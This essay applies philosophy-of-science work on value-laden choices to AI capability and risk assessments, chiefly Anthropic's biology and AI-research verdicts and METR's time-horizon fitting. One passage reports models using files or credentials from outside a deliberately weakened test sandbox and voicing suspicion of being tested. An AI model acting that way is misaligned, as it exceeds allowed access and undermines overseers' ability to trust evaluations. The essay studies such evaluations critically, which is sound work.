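# Limits on disclosing value choices in complex technical assessments

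## What value transparency requires

Value transparency means telling the people who rely on a technical assessment which values shaped it, or which values it serves. Philosophers of science developed the idea for fields such as climate modelling and chemical safety, where specialists make judgment calls that affect people who may never hear of them. Assessments of advanced AI models now raise the same problem. When a developer or government institute tests a model and publishes a verdict on how dangerous it is, it makes many choices that could reasonably have been different. Disclosing those choices is a common remedy, but it helps only to the extent that assessors notice the choices they made and readers can use the information.

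### Value-laden choices and inductive risk

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its models a 100-question test on the laboratory skills needed to make a dangerous virus and applies stricter safeguards to any that reach a set mark. Models that could help an attacker score 70 on average, harmless ones score 50, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. A mark of 60 would miss about 16% of the dangerous models and raise a false alarm on about 16% of the harmless ones. Raising the mark to 70 would cut false alarms to about 2%, but half of the dangerous models would be released with ordinary safeguards. Lowering it to 50 would miss only about 2% of the dangerous models but raise a false alarm on half of the harmless ones.

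The scores alone do not settle where the mark belongs. Let $p$ be the share of models that are dangerous, $c_M$ the cost of missing one and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm. The mark with the lowest expected cost is

$$t^* = 60 + 5\ln\frac{c_F\,(1-p)}{c_M\,p}$$

If half the models are dangerous and both errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 60. Somebody who thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm should set it at about 48.5, and somebody with the opposite view should set it at about 71.5. Both have read the data correctly, but they disagree about how much weight to give the researchers who would lose a useful tool to a false alarm and the people an attack would harm.

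Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion when different errors have different consequences. It also arises well outside AI. *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication* (Intemann, 2024) gives the example of toxic substances, where an assessor may give more weight to risks to human health or to the risk of overregulation. Kevin Elliott, a philosopher of science at Michigan State University, gave another example in an interview with Nash in *Values in Science & Science in Normative Theorising*. Data on the promotion of women in universities may suggest a disparity, but how much evidence someone requires before inferring discrimination depends on which mistake they most want to avoid.

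Inductive risk is not the only source of value-laden choices. A choice is value-laden when it meets two conditions. First, it is contingent, meaning that a competent person with the same evidence, methods and resources could reasonably have chosen differently. Second, the reasonable options differ in their possible effects on things people care about. Adding up the test scores is not contingent, since nobody could reasonably add them another way. The typeface of the report is contingent, but it affects hardly anyone's welfare. The pass mark meets both conditions, and so does the choice of a research question. As Elliott pointed out to Nash, agricultural researchers who work on higher-yielding seeds rather than ecologically gentler farming serve some people's interests over others', even if no value consciously influenced them.

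The definition leaves out what the chooser was thinking. Philosophers have often failed to distinguish motives from effects, and Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four senses of the term. The values at issue are "non-epistemic" ones such as health or equality, as opposed to accuracy or explanatory power. In the rational sense, a choice is value-laden when values justify it. In the motivational sense, it is value-laden when values move the person who makes it, consciously or not. In the causal sense, it is value-laden when the fact that someone holds a value influenced it. For example, a biologist who breaks down data by sex because the US National Institutes of Health encouraged the practice in 2015 may have no view about gender equality. In the objectual sense, a choice is value-laden when it promotes or impedes something people value, as when meteorologists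 tune a storm-surge model that local governments later use to order evacuations.

For disclosure, the objectual sense matters most. If an engineer copied the mark of 70 from last year's template, no value motivated the choice, but half of the dangerous models still get through. Ward discusses a "randomizer reply", on which scientists could in principle always escape value-laden choices by picking at random. Tossing a coin between 50 and 70 would remove the motive, but it would still set a mark, and somebody would bear the resulting errors. The engineer would also need values to defend the number if asked. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, holds that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as a claim about justification, on which people need values to justify running one risk of error over another, whatever led them to do so.

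### Elliott's three conditions

In his 2017 book *A Tapestry of Values*, Elliott proposed three conditions for handling such choices well. The first is transparency, which means that scientists should disclose what went into their work, including data, methods, models and background assumptions, clearly enough for outsiders to see which values it supports or reflects. The second is representativeness, which means that clear and widely recognised ethical principles should guide the values in science and that, where principles are less settled, scientists should use values that "represent broad societal priorities". Elliott (2018) quotes that line from the book in a reply to critics, also titled *A Tapestry of Values*. The third is engagement, which, as he explained it to Nash, means that scientists should involve key stakeholders in identifying important value judgments and considering how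 to address them.

A developer who took all three seriously would publish the pass mark with its error rates and choose a mark that fits what the public thinks about the two kinds of error. They would also let biosecurity specialists and ordinary users debate the number before it is final.

The critics, philosophers Heather Douglas, Janet Kourany and Matthew Brown, liked the book, but Kourany and Brown worried that it gave too little guidance on judging values. Elliott answered by spelling out the conditions and loosening them into "rules of thumb" that are neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. Transparency alone may sometimes be adequate. Where it is hard to achieve, scientists can rely on widely accepted value judgments instead. Some cases may call for a combination, perhaps with further conditions. Each condition also comes in degrees. Douglas had pointed out that nobody achieves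 perfect transparency; similarly, a society can agree more or less about a value, and an engagement exercise can be more or less open to the people it affects. Anyone who applies the conditions therefore has to decide which of them matter in the case at hand, and how far. That seems right, but it also makes the conditions hard to fail, since a developer who publishes even a few pages on its methods has been transparent to some degree.

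Elliott values transparency because it lets people "opt out". A reader who spots a value judgment they reject can at least dismiss the result. They can also pursue research based on other assumptions, or use the published data to draw their own conclusions. This last option is easy with the pass mark, since anyone who has the raw score can apply their own mark.

Elliott concedes two weaknesses in value transparency. Science contains too many value judgments for researchers to disclose them all, and he doubts that they recognise many of them. Readers also often cannot work out what the result would have been under other values, because the published information does not allow it and a new study would cost too much. Here he borrows the philosopher Andrew Schroeder's distinction between fixed values and ones a user can assess. Suppose the developer spent two days trying to get the best performance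 out of its model when it could have spent two months. Even if it publishes both the score and the time spent, readers cannot calculate what the score would have been after two months.

Elliott thinks representativeness and engagement can make up some of this loss. He also sees some room for scientists to leave controversial choices to others. He told Nash that they can report the state of the evidence without drawing a conclusion, or give the result under several assumptions. Economists, for instance, can show how the estimated cost of climate change varies with the rate at which they discount future harm. The developer in the example could similarly publish scores with no mark. But it would already have chosen the questions and the two days. Elliott thinks that in science generally, too, implicit judgments will probably have affected how researchers collected and analysed the evidence before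 anyone presents the options.

### What a disclosure has to achieve

For a disclosure to work, the assessor must be aware of the choice and able to state it (explicitness), the information must reach the right audience (openness), and that audience must be able to understand and use it (comprehensibility). Explicitness comes first because nobody can disclose a choice they have not noticed. The engineer who copied the mark from a template fails on explicitness. A developer that states the mark only in a technical appendix may fail on openness, if the officials who rely on the verdict never see the appendix. If they see it but cannot tell what a mark of 70 implies, the disclosure fails on comprehensibility.

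Retrospective value transparency means disclosing the values that influenced a choice. For example, the developer might explain that it set the mark at 70 because human experts average 70 and it wanted to spare its customers needless restrictions. Under prospective value transparency, the assessor discloses how relying on the choice will affect things people value. Here, that would mean disclosing that with the mark at 70, about half of all dangerous models would be released under ordinary safeguards. Prospective disclosure is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an assessment, because a reader could know all of the developer's motives without knowing how many dangerous models get through. Retrospective disclosure also reveals little when nobody had a value in mind. But prospective disclosure is harder to provide, because the assessor has to predict consequences and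 may not mean the same thing as the reader by a word like "safety".

Disclosures also differ in how much they demand of the assessor. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency* (2025), Metzen distinguished three grades, adapting a scheme from political theory. Mere transparency is the release of information, whether or not anyone can follow it. The British government practised it during the COVID-19 pandemic when, after criticism, it disclosed the members and minutes of its scientific advisory group. Publicity requires that the intended audience can follow the information and judge its status, for instance whether a claim rests on evidence or is speculation. Accountability also requires that the audience can object or impose sanctions, and that the expert takes the reaction into account. Formal sanctions on scientific experts are rare, so their accountability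 is mostly what political theorists call deliberative, meaning that the expert explains and justifies a claim and responds to criticism.

Mere transparency about the pass mark would mean putting the number in the appendix, and publicity would mean stating plainly how many dangerous and harmless models it would misclassify. Accountability would also require the developer to answer a biosecurity expert who thinks 70 is reckless. That exchange can also make value choices more explicit, since outsiders sometimes see a choice that the assessor made without noticing. Metzen cites the women's health movement, which exposed problematic background assumptions in medical research and included researchers and practitioners from the start.

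According to Metzen, each grade of transparency can backfire. Merely disclosing interests may make a trustworthy expert look compromised. It may even make advice worse, because some advisers feel freer to slant it once they have warned the listener. Publicity pressures experts to offer reasons the public can follow, which may not be their real reasons. Accountability gives hostile critics an opening, and climate scientists have faced enough of them that it is plausible some now understate their findings. Metzen considers these dangers plausible but treats their size as an empirical question.

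Her grades extend the scheme in Elliott (2020), *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science*, which sorts forms of transparency along eight dimensions: purpose, audience, content, timing, venue, dangers, who discloses, and how they identify and clarify what to disclose. The dimensions depend on one another. For example, a disclosure meant to improve policymaking has policymakers as its audience.

### Why anyone wants it

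Transparency matters because most people who act on a technical assessment cannot redo it. If the assessor settles a trade-off without disclosing it, they unknowingly act on the assessor's values and lose some of their autonomy. Metzen discusses the example of a city manager planning for floods under climate change. If she knows which modelling choices lie behind a projection, she can use one that covers worst cases when protecting citizens comes first, or one limited to plausible cases when the city would rather not pay for defences it may never need. In public decisions, disclosure also protects democratic legitimacy, because an undisclosed choice means that an unelected specialist has made part of the city's policy. Disclosure also makes criticism possible, since people cannot criticise a choice they don't know about.

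The remaining reason is warranted trust, meaning trust that a person has good reasons for. According to Intemann, laypeople need reason to believe that an expert is in a position to know, follows reliable standards, is honest, and has good will towards the people affected. She argues that disclosure can supply some evidence for each. Experts who point out a value judgment admit that their expertise stops there, are open about having made it, allow others to correct it, and treat the audience as able to decide for itself. The norm she defends covers only assumptions that could foreseeably affect what laypeople conclude or do.

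It is less clear whether disclosure raises trust in practice. Intemann reports a 2017 experiment in which scientists who revealed their values were most likely to lose credibility with people who did not share them, and a 2022 study that found no such loss. She adds that a fall in trust need not count against disclosure, because many people falsely believe that good science is free of values, and trust based on that belief was unwarranted to begin with.

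### What an AI assessment looks like

Developers of AI models publish two kinds of judgment that are easily confused. A capability assessment uses tests to estimate what a model can do. A risk assessment combines the test results with assumptions about users, safeguards and circumstances to estimate how likely and how severe harm is. The work typically starts from a threat model, a description of who or what could cause harm with the model and by which steps. Testers turn some of those steps into tasks. They then work on elicitation, using prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to get the model to show its full ability. The developer compares the results with a threshold, decides on safeguards and reports all this in a system card, the document that accompanies a release.

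Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows the sequence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic set out threat models centred on biology. Its tests included trials of how much a model helps people acquire a biological weapon, long virology tasks, attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders, and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the degree of help that its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards are meant for, so it released the model under those safeguards. Acting on "cannot rule out" means accepting a possible false alarm to avoid missing a danger, which corresponds to a low mark in the invented test.

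Later verdicts rely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports tests on chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research and "high-stakes misalignment" (roughly, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). It concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, bases its verdict partly on the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Such a verdict carries over the choices made in the older assessment, so readers who want to examine those choices have to go back to the older card.

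The difference between capability and risk is clearest when one model comes in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both have the same underlying ability, but the risk depends on the safeguards and on who gets access.

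MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision describes Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which is whether the model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic ran automated tests and tests with human participants or graders, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this. Such a verdict can be very short, but to reach it from the tests, somebody had to decide what counts as replacing an expert and how much evidence is enough to say no.

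## Where value choices enter an AI risk assessment

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it judged that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. In the system card's summary, Anthropic justifies this verdict on the grounds that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had justified the Mythos 5.1 verdict in much the same way, because that model had not significantly improved on the weaknesses of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic called the Mythos 5 verdict, from June, "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The Opus 5.5 summary does not mention that doubt.

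The Mythos 5.1 card shows the choices behind these verdicts most clearly. In it, Anthropic describes its tests at length and explains which weaknesses it considers disqualifying.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, use an AI model to make a known weapon. In CB-2, a team uses the AI model in place of the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need to make a new weapon. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the open question about Mythos 5.1 was whether it had CB-2 capabilities.

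Anthropic ran two automated tests on this question with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one, the model receives RNA sequences and their scores without being told what the scores measure, then predicts the scores of further sequences and designs new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 beat at least three quarters of them at design and nine tenths at prediction. In the other, the model predicts which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge, Mythos 5.1 did better than a standard program built for such predictions.

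Anthropic also relied on exercises with people. In one, specialists in chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. In another exercise, five teams of biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop fungus. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

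Despite the strong results, Anthropic rejected CB-2 because of four weaknesses that appeared mainly in the exercises with people. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misreported the findings of papers it cited, and wrote laboratory plans that contained confident guesses or ignored practical limits. These are serious defects in a would-be specialist, and the verdict may well be right, but Anthropic made value-laden choices at every step in reaching it. The table gives one choice for each step.

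| Step | Choice for Mythos 5.1 | Reasonable alternative | Error the alternative makes likelier | What Anthropic discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Mainly catastrophic attacks | Smaller attacks as well | False alarm | Choice and reason |
| Tests | Written plans and computer tasks | Require success in a laboratory | Missed danger | Choice and reason |
| Elicitation | Two hours of tool use on the RNA task | A full day | False alarm | Choice, with some evidence of the effect |
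| Human comparison | Specialists who also use the model | Specialists who work without it | False alarm | Choice only |
| Scoring | Average of eight attempts on the RNA task | Best of eight | False alarm | Choice and effect |
| Threshold | The model can replace a world-leading specialist | The model greatly helps an expert team | False alarm | Choice and reason |
| Safeguards | Stricter biology safeguards even below CB-2 | Stricter safeguards only above CB-2 | Missed danger | Choice and reason |
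| Rating | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty | Above CB-2 unless the evidence rules it out | False alarm | Choice, but not why doubt counts this way |

Anthropic states all eight choices and gives a reason for half of them. It seldom explains how the alternative would have affected the result, which is what a reader most needs to know when deciding whether to rely on the verdict.

### Choices that could have changed the result

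The choice of threshold probably matters most. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help the well-resourced attackers described in the CB-2 threat model. It still placed the model below CB-2, because that threshold requires a model to replace a scarce specialist. If Anthropic had set the threshold at significant help, it would have reached the opposite verdict on the same evidence. It chose replacement on the grounds that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. That is a good reason if the teams of concern have no such specialist, but a weaker one for a state programme that already employs several and mainly wants to work faster.

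Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the RNA task under two sets of conditions. In the first, the model had up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In the second, it had up to 24 hours, two million tokens, and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. Anthropic does not compare the second set of results with the human ones because the human participants never saw earlier attempts. This is fair if the aim is to compare a model with people under similar conditions. However, an attacker can take a day and reuse old work, so the two-hour score may understate what the model would contribute to an attack.

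In the exercises with people, participants generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training that tends to make a model refuse requests about weapons. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses it found are somewhat more pronounced in this version, yet those weaknesses determined the verdict. It says that this concern modestly reduces its confidence, but that it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model. The disclosure is candid, but readers cannot work out how the experts would have rated the final model, so this value is fixed in Schroeder's terms.

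The choice of human comparison in the crop exercise affected the result in two opposing ways. CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a specialist, so the natural comparison would be between generalists with the model and specialists without it, but in the exercise the specialists had it too. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, which suggests that unaided specialists would have done worse, making the generalists look better. But the specialists were biologists with doctorates and a background in plant disease, and Anthropic does not claim that they were world leaders in the field. Stronger specialists would have made the generalists look worse. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

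Scoring is the easiest choice to check. Anthropic set two thresholds for the RNA task: a model passes the lower one if its average score beats 75% of the human participants, and the higher one if its average beats the best of them. One of the eight Mythos 5.1 attempts beat the best human at prediction. An attacker who could recognise the best attempt would care about that attempt, not the average. But recognising it may take laboratory work, which is a reason to prefer the average. Anthropic reports the individual result, so readers who disagree with the averaging can at least see what difference it makes.

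A less visible choice is what role to give the automated tests as a whole. Anthropic treats them as necessary but not sufficient for a judgment about CB-2, so a poor score would be strong evidence against a dangerous capability, while a good score leaves the judgment to the experts. This makes sense, because predicting how a virus shell assembles falls far short of building a weapon. But as models get better at the tests, the verdict depends more on the impressions of a small group of people.

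### Which trend to compare with

Baselines matter just as much outside biology. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. To judge the speed-up, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

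Anthropic did not run many of the automated research tasks it used to rely on for Mythos 5.1, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them. Its most important evidence on replacement was the staff's experience of working with the model. To assess speed, it used internal measures, many of them withheld from the public, and an index that combines many tests into one capability score. Mythos 5.1 is above the long-run trend on that index but roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series. Anthropic concluded that the score does not suggest further acceleration.

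Whether that is reassuring depends on the question. The recent trend is the right baseline for judging whether Mythos 5.1 changed anything, but a poor one for judging whether progress has become much faster than it used to be, because it already includes the speed-up. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. There, Anthropic finds that a change of slope now describes the scores better than the one-time jump it had reported before. A one-time jump implies that progress returned to its old speed at a higher level, while a change of slope implies that it is still faster. The September verdict therefore depended partly on a modelling choice that Anthropic dropped about two months later.

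Readers can also overestimate what outside tests establish. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that external testing of the model's AI research abilities was consistent with its own conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks with 10 business days of access. METR says it did not intend to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who sees only the word "consistent" may assume that METR checked the threshold.

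### From capability to risk

Even a perfect capability assessment would not establish the level of risk. In its CB-1 verdict, Anthropic assumes that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help a person with basic training make a known weapon. It still considers the catastrophic risk low, though not negligible, because of its safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen conversations as they happen, block dangerous requests. Anthropic also controls who is exempt from them, pays people to report ways around them, and protects the model against theft.

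To get from the capability to the rating, assessors have to judge how many people would try to misuse the model, how many would get past the classifiers, and how many of those would fail for other reasons. The biology tests measure none of this. Two people could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether the risk is low, because one might credit the classifiers with stopping nearly every serious attempt while the other might assume that a determined group will eventually get through.

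Crediting safeguards can also reduce scrutiny of a model's capabilities. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. This saves effort where the answer would change nothing. But a reader who trusts the safeguards less than Anthropic does may find that nobody has examined the capability closely enough to support a judgment that doesn't depend on them.

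Stricter safeguards also have a downside, which falls mostly on legitimate users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Claude Fable 5.2, the general-access version, than with Fable 5.1. Biology blocks fell by about 40%. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, a large share of the earlier blocks were probably false alarms that added little safety. In September, a biologist whose work Fable 5.1 refused had no way of knowing that.

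Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment separately, and the tests leave even more of this rating to judgment. In July, Anthropic rated the risk very low for its general-access models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card gives no probability for either rating, so readers can tell that Anthropic became more worried but not by how much.

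The rating rests on an argument with many parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) presents its case on sabotage by AI models as a list of numbered claims, starting with prior expectations and moving on to alignment test results. Anthropic now explains which claims have changed for each new model. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model's greater abilities weaken two main claims, but it leaves five others unchanged and keeps the rating because it thinks the remaining support is more than enough. He broadly accepts the result but fears that the method favours old arguments, since each change on its own looks too small to overturn them.

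The evidence for such claims can be ambiguous. Help Net Security reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment they were not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Somebody has to decide how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it rates the risk as low.

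### How small choices add up

None of these choices needs to be large to matter. Take an invented case in which a developer sets a model 100 tasks and will declare it dangerous if it solves at least as many as human experts do on average. The model solves 40 and the experts average 50, so the developer declares it safe. Three earlier choices went into those numbers:

- The developer spent two days on elicitation. Two weeks would have raised the model's score by 4.
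- It allowed one attempt at each task. A second attempt would also have raised the score by 4.
- It recruited experts with at least ten years of experience. Experts with at least five years would have averaged 46.

Suppose the effects add up. Changing any one choice leaves the model 6 points below the experts' score, and changing any two leaves it 2 points below. If the developer changes all three, the model scores 48 against the experts' 46, and the verdict reverses.

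A careful reviewer could easily miss this. Reviewers usually check a result by varying one assumption at a time, and here each check would still give the verdict "safe". Counting combinations doesn't help much either, because only one of the eight gives the verdict "dangerous", and that one may best describe a real attack, in which the attackers are patient, try more than once, and would otherwise have hired an ordinary professional.

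The choices also become harder to see at each later stage of the work. The people who score the test take the elicitation budget as given, and whoever compares the score with the experts' average takes the scoring as given. When the developer reports that the model is "below expert level", the only visible choice is the use of experts as the threshold. A reader who objects to the verdict will probably argue about that choice, even though making the other three differently would be enough to reverse the verdict.

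Some choices will cancel out. In the crop exercise, for example, giving the specialists the model made the generalists look worse, while the lack of world-leading specialists may have made the generalists look better. But an assessor who consistently worries more about false alarms than about missed dangers will tend to push the result in the same direction at every step, perhaps without noticing.

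Choices can also add up across releases. Anthropic found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. thezvi calls the biology results for Mythos 5.2 another modest improvement. Yet in Anthropic's planning exercises, graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, a rise of almost 80% in about seven weeks. No plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2. But he wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without one, a series of small steps could take a model past a point Anthropic would have called dangerous if it had seen the whole change at once.

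### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Developers can guard against some of these errors by deciding how to classify a model when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it treats its recent models as if they do. OpenAI has likewise treated models as reaching a capability level as a precaution, or because it could not rule the level out. This practice makes the burden of proof explicit, so readers can say whether they agree with it.

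Anthropic treats uncertainty the opposite way for CB-2. It is somewhat uncertain about its verdict on Mythos 5.1 but still concludes that the model does not cross the threshold. It partly compensates by applying stricter biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1 than to weaker models such as Opus 5. That may be a sensible compromise, but Anthropic does not explain why uncertainty is enough to place a model above CB-1 but not above CB-2.

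The dispute over AI research shows how much the burden of proof can matter. In its system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 does not double the pace of its research. thezvi objects that the point estimate was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits came out at 2 or more. These figures put the best guess below the threshold, but nobody could confidently rule out a doubling. Anthropic's policy also applies if the company either observes or expects the specified acceleration. thezvi reports that the day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned share sale to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card and the filing differ in whether they count expectations.

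A precautionary rule does not change the earlier choices, because it applies only to the doubt that remains after the tests. Suppose the developer in the invented case decides to treat any model within 5 points of the experts as dangerous. The rule would cover the model if the developer had made any two of the three choices differently. With the choices the developer made, the gap is 10 points, so the rule does not cover the model.

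## One capability estimate, choice by choice

Anthropic states many of its choices but seldom shows how a different one would have changed the result. METR does show this for its time horizon estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that METR expects the model to complete at a stated success rate. Few capability estimates are as open to inspection. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of its latest estimates, links to the analysis code and the raw data. In March 2026 METR published a review of its assumptions that shows what estimates other assumptions would have produced.

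### From tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The current version has 228, which METR sorts into about 80 families of similar tasks. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of problems mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, takes people about 56 minutes, and others take many hours. The last five are machine learning research projects from a set called RE-Bench, and each represents eight hours of an expert's work.

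To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. When METR has no usable time for a task, a researcher estimates one. In *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an interview transcript from The Transcript Desk, David Rein of METR says that about a third of the task lengths are such estimates. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

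The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, so somebody has to choose a pass mark. For RE-Bench, Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

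Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which $p$ is one half. METR picks the $h$ and $\beta$ for each model that make its observed passes and fails most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks has as much influence as four unrelated tasks.

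Solving the equation for $t$ gives the task length at any success rate $q$:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{50\%} = h, \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

People often misread these figures. A 50% horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the figure does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at how it did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

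### Why the two horizons can move apart

Suppose two analysts fit curves to the same model's results and make slightly different assumptions. The parameters here are invented:

| | Slope $\beta$ | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance on a 1-hour task | Chance on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 0.6 | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 82% | 40% |
| Second analyst | 0.95 | 9 hours | 2.1 hours | 89% | 28% |

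The second analyst reports a 50% horizon a quarter shorter than the first analyst's and an 80% horizon about three quarters longer. The two curves cross at tasks of about five and a half hours. The second curve makes the model look more capable on shorter tasks and less capable on longer ones.

Suppose a developer applies stricter safeguards to any model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours or more. Switching from the first analysis to the second would mean the safeguards no longer apply to this model. If the rule were instead an 80% horizon of 2 hours or more, the same switch would impose them. Either rule could be sensible. A model that fails half the time may still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly and keep whatever works. Reliability matters more if the worry is a model acting unsupervised, because one mistake could expose it. So we can't say which analysis is more cautious without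 knowing which figure a decision uses.

The invented numbers are close to a real case. Alexander Barry, who wrote the March review for METR, changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's results. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

This happens because a logistic curve steep enough to fit the long tasks predicts almost certain success on the short ones, and real models occasionally fail those. A failure that the curve gave a 0.1% probability lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, while one it gave a 10% probability lowers it by 2.3. A flatter curve avoids the large losses, but it also raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make a model appear better at very long ones. Among the models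 Barry examined, only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop in this experiment, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of its curve.

The 80% horizon is also less well supported than readers may assume. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original paper's main authors called it "kind of an afterthought". METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve rather than estimating it independently. As a result, a model that improves on hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easy ones.

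### The regularisation error

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not find the best-fitting curve at all. If $L$ is the weighted log-likelihood of the results, it chose $h$ and $\beta$ to maximise

$$C \cdot L(h,\beta) - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

Statisticians call this technique regularisation and use it to keep a model from fitting noise. Subtracting $\beta^2$ penalises steep slopes, so every fitted curve came out slightly flatter than the data warranted. Barry calls this a mistake and sees little justification for pulling the slopes towards zero.

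The mistake raised $h$ for strong models and lowered it for weak ones. The penalty does not involve $h$, so for any slope the best $h$ still makes the weighted totals of predicted and observed successes equal. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon. Flattening the model's curve lowers the predicted success on all of them, so $h$ has to rise to restore the total. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so flattening raises the predicted success on them and $h$ has to fall. Models in between moved less, and 80% horizons generally came out too low for all models.

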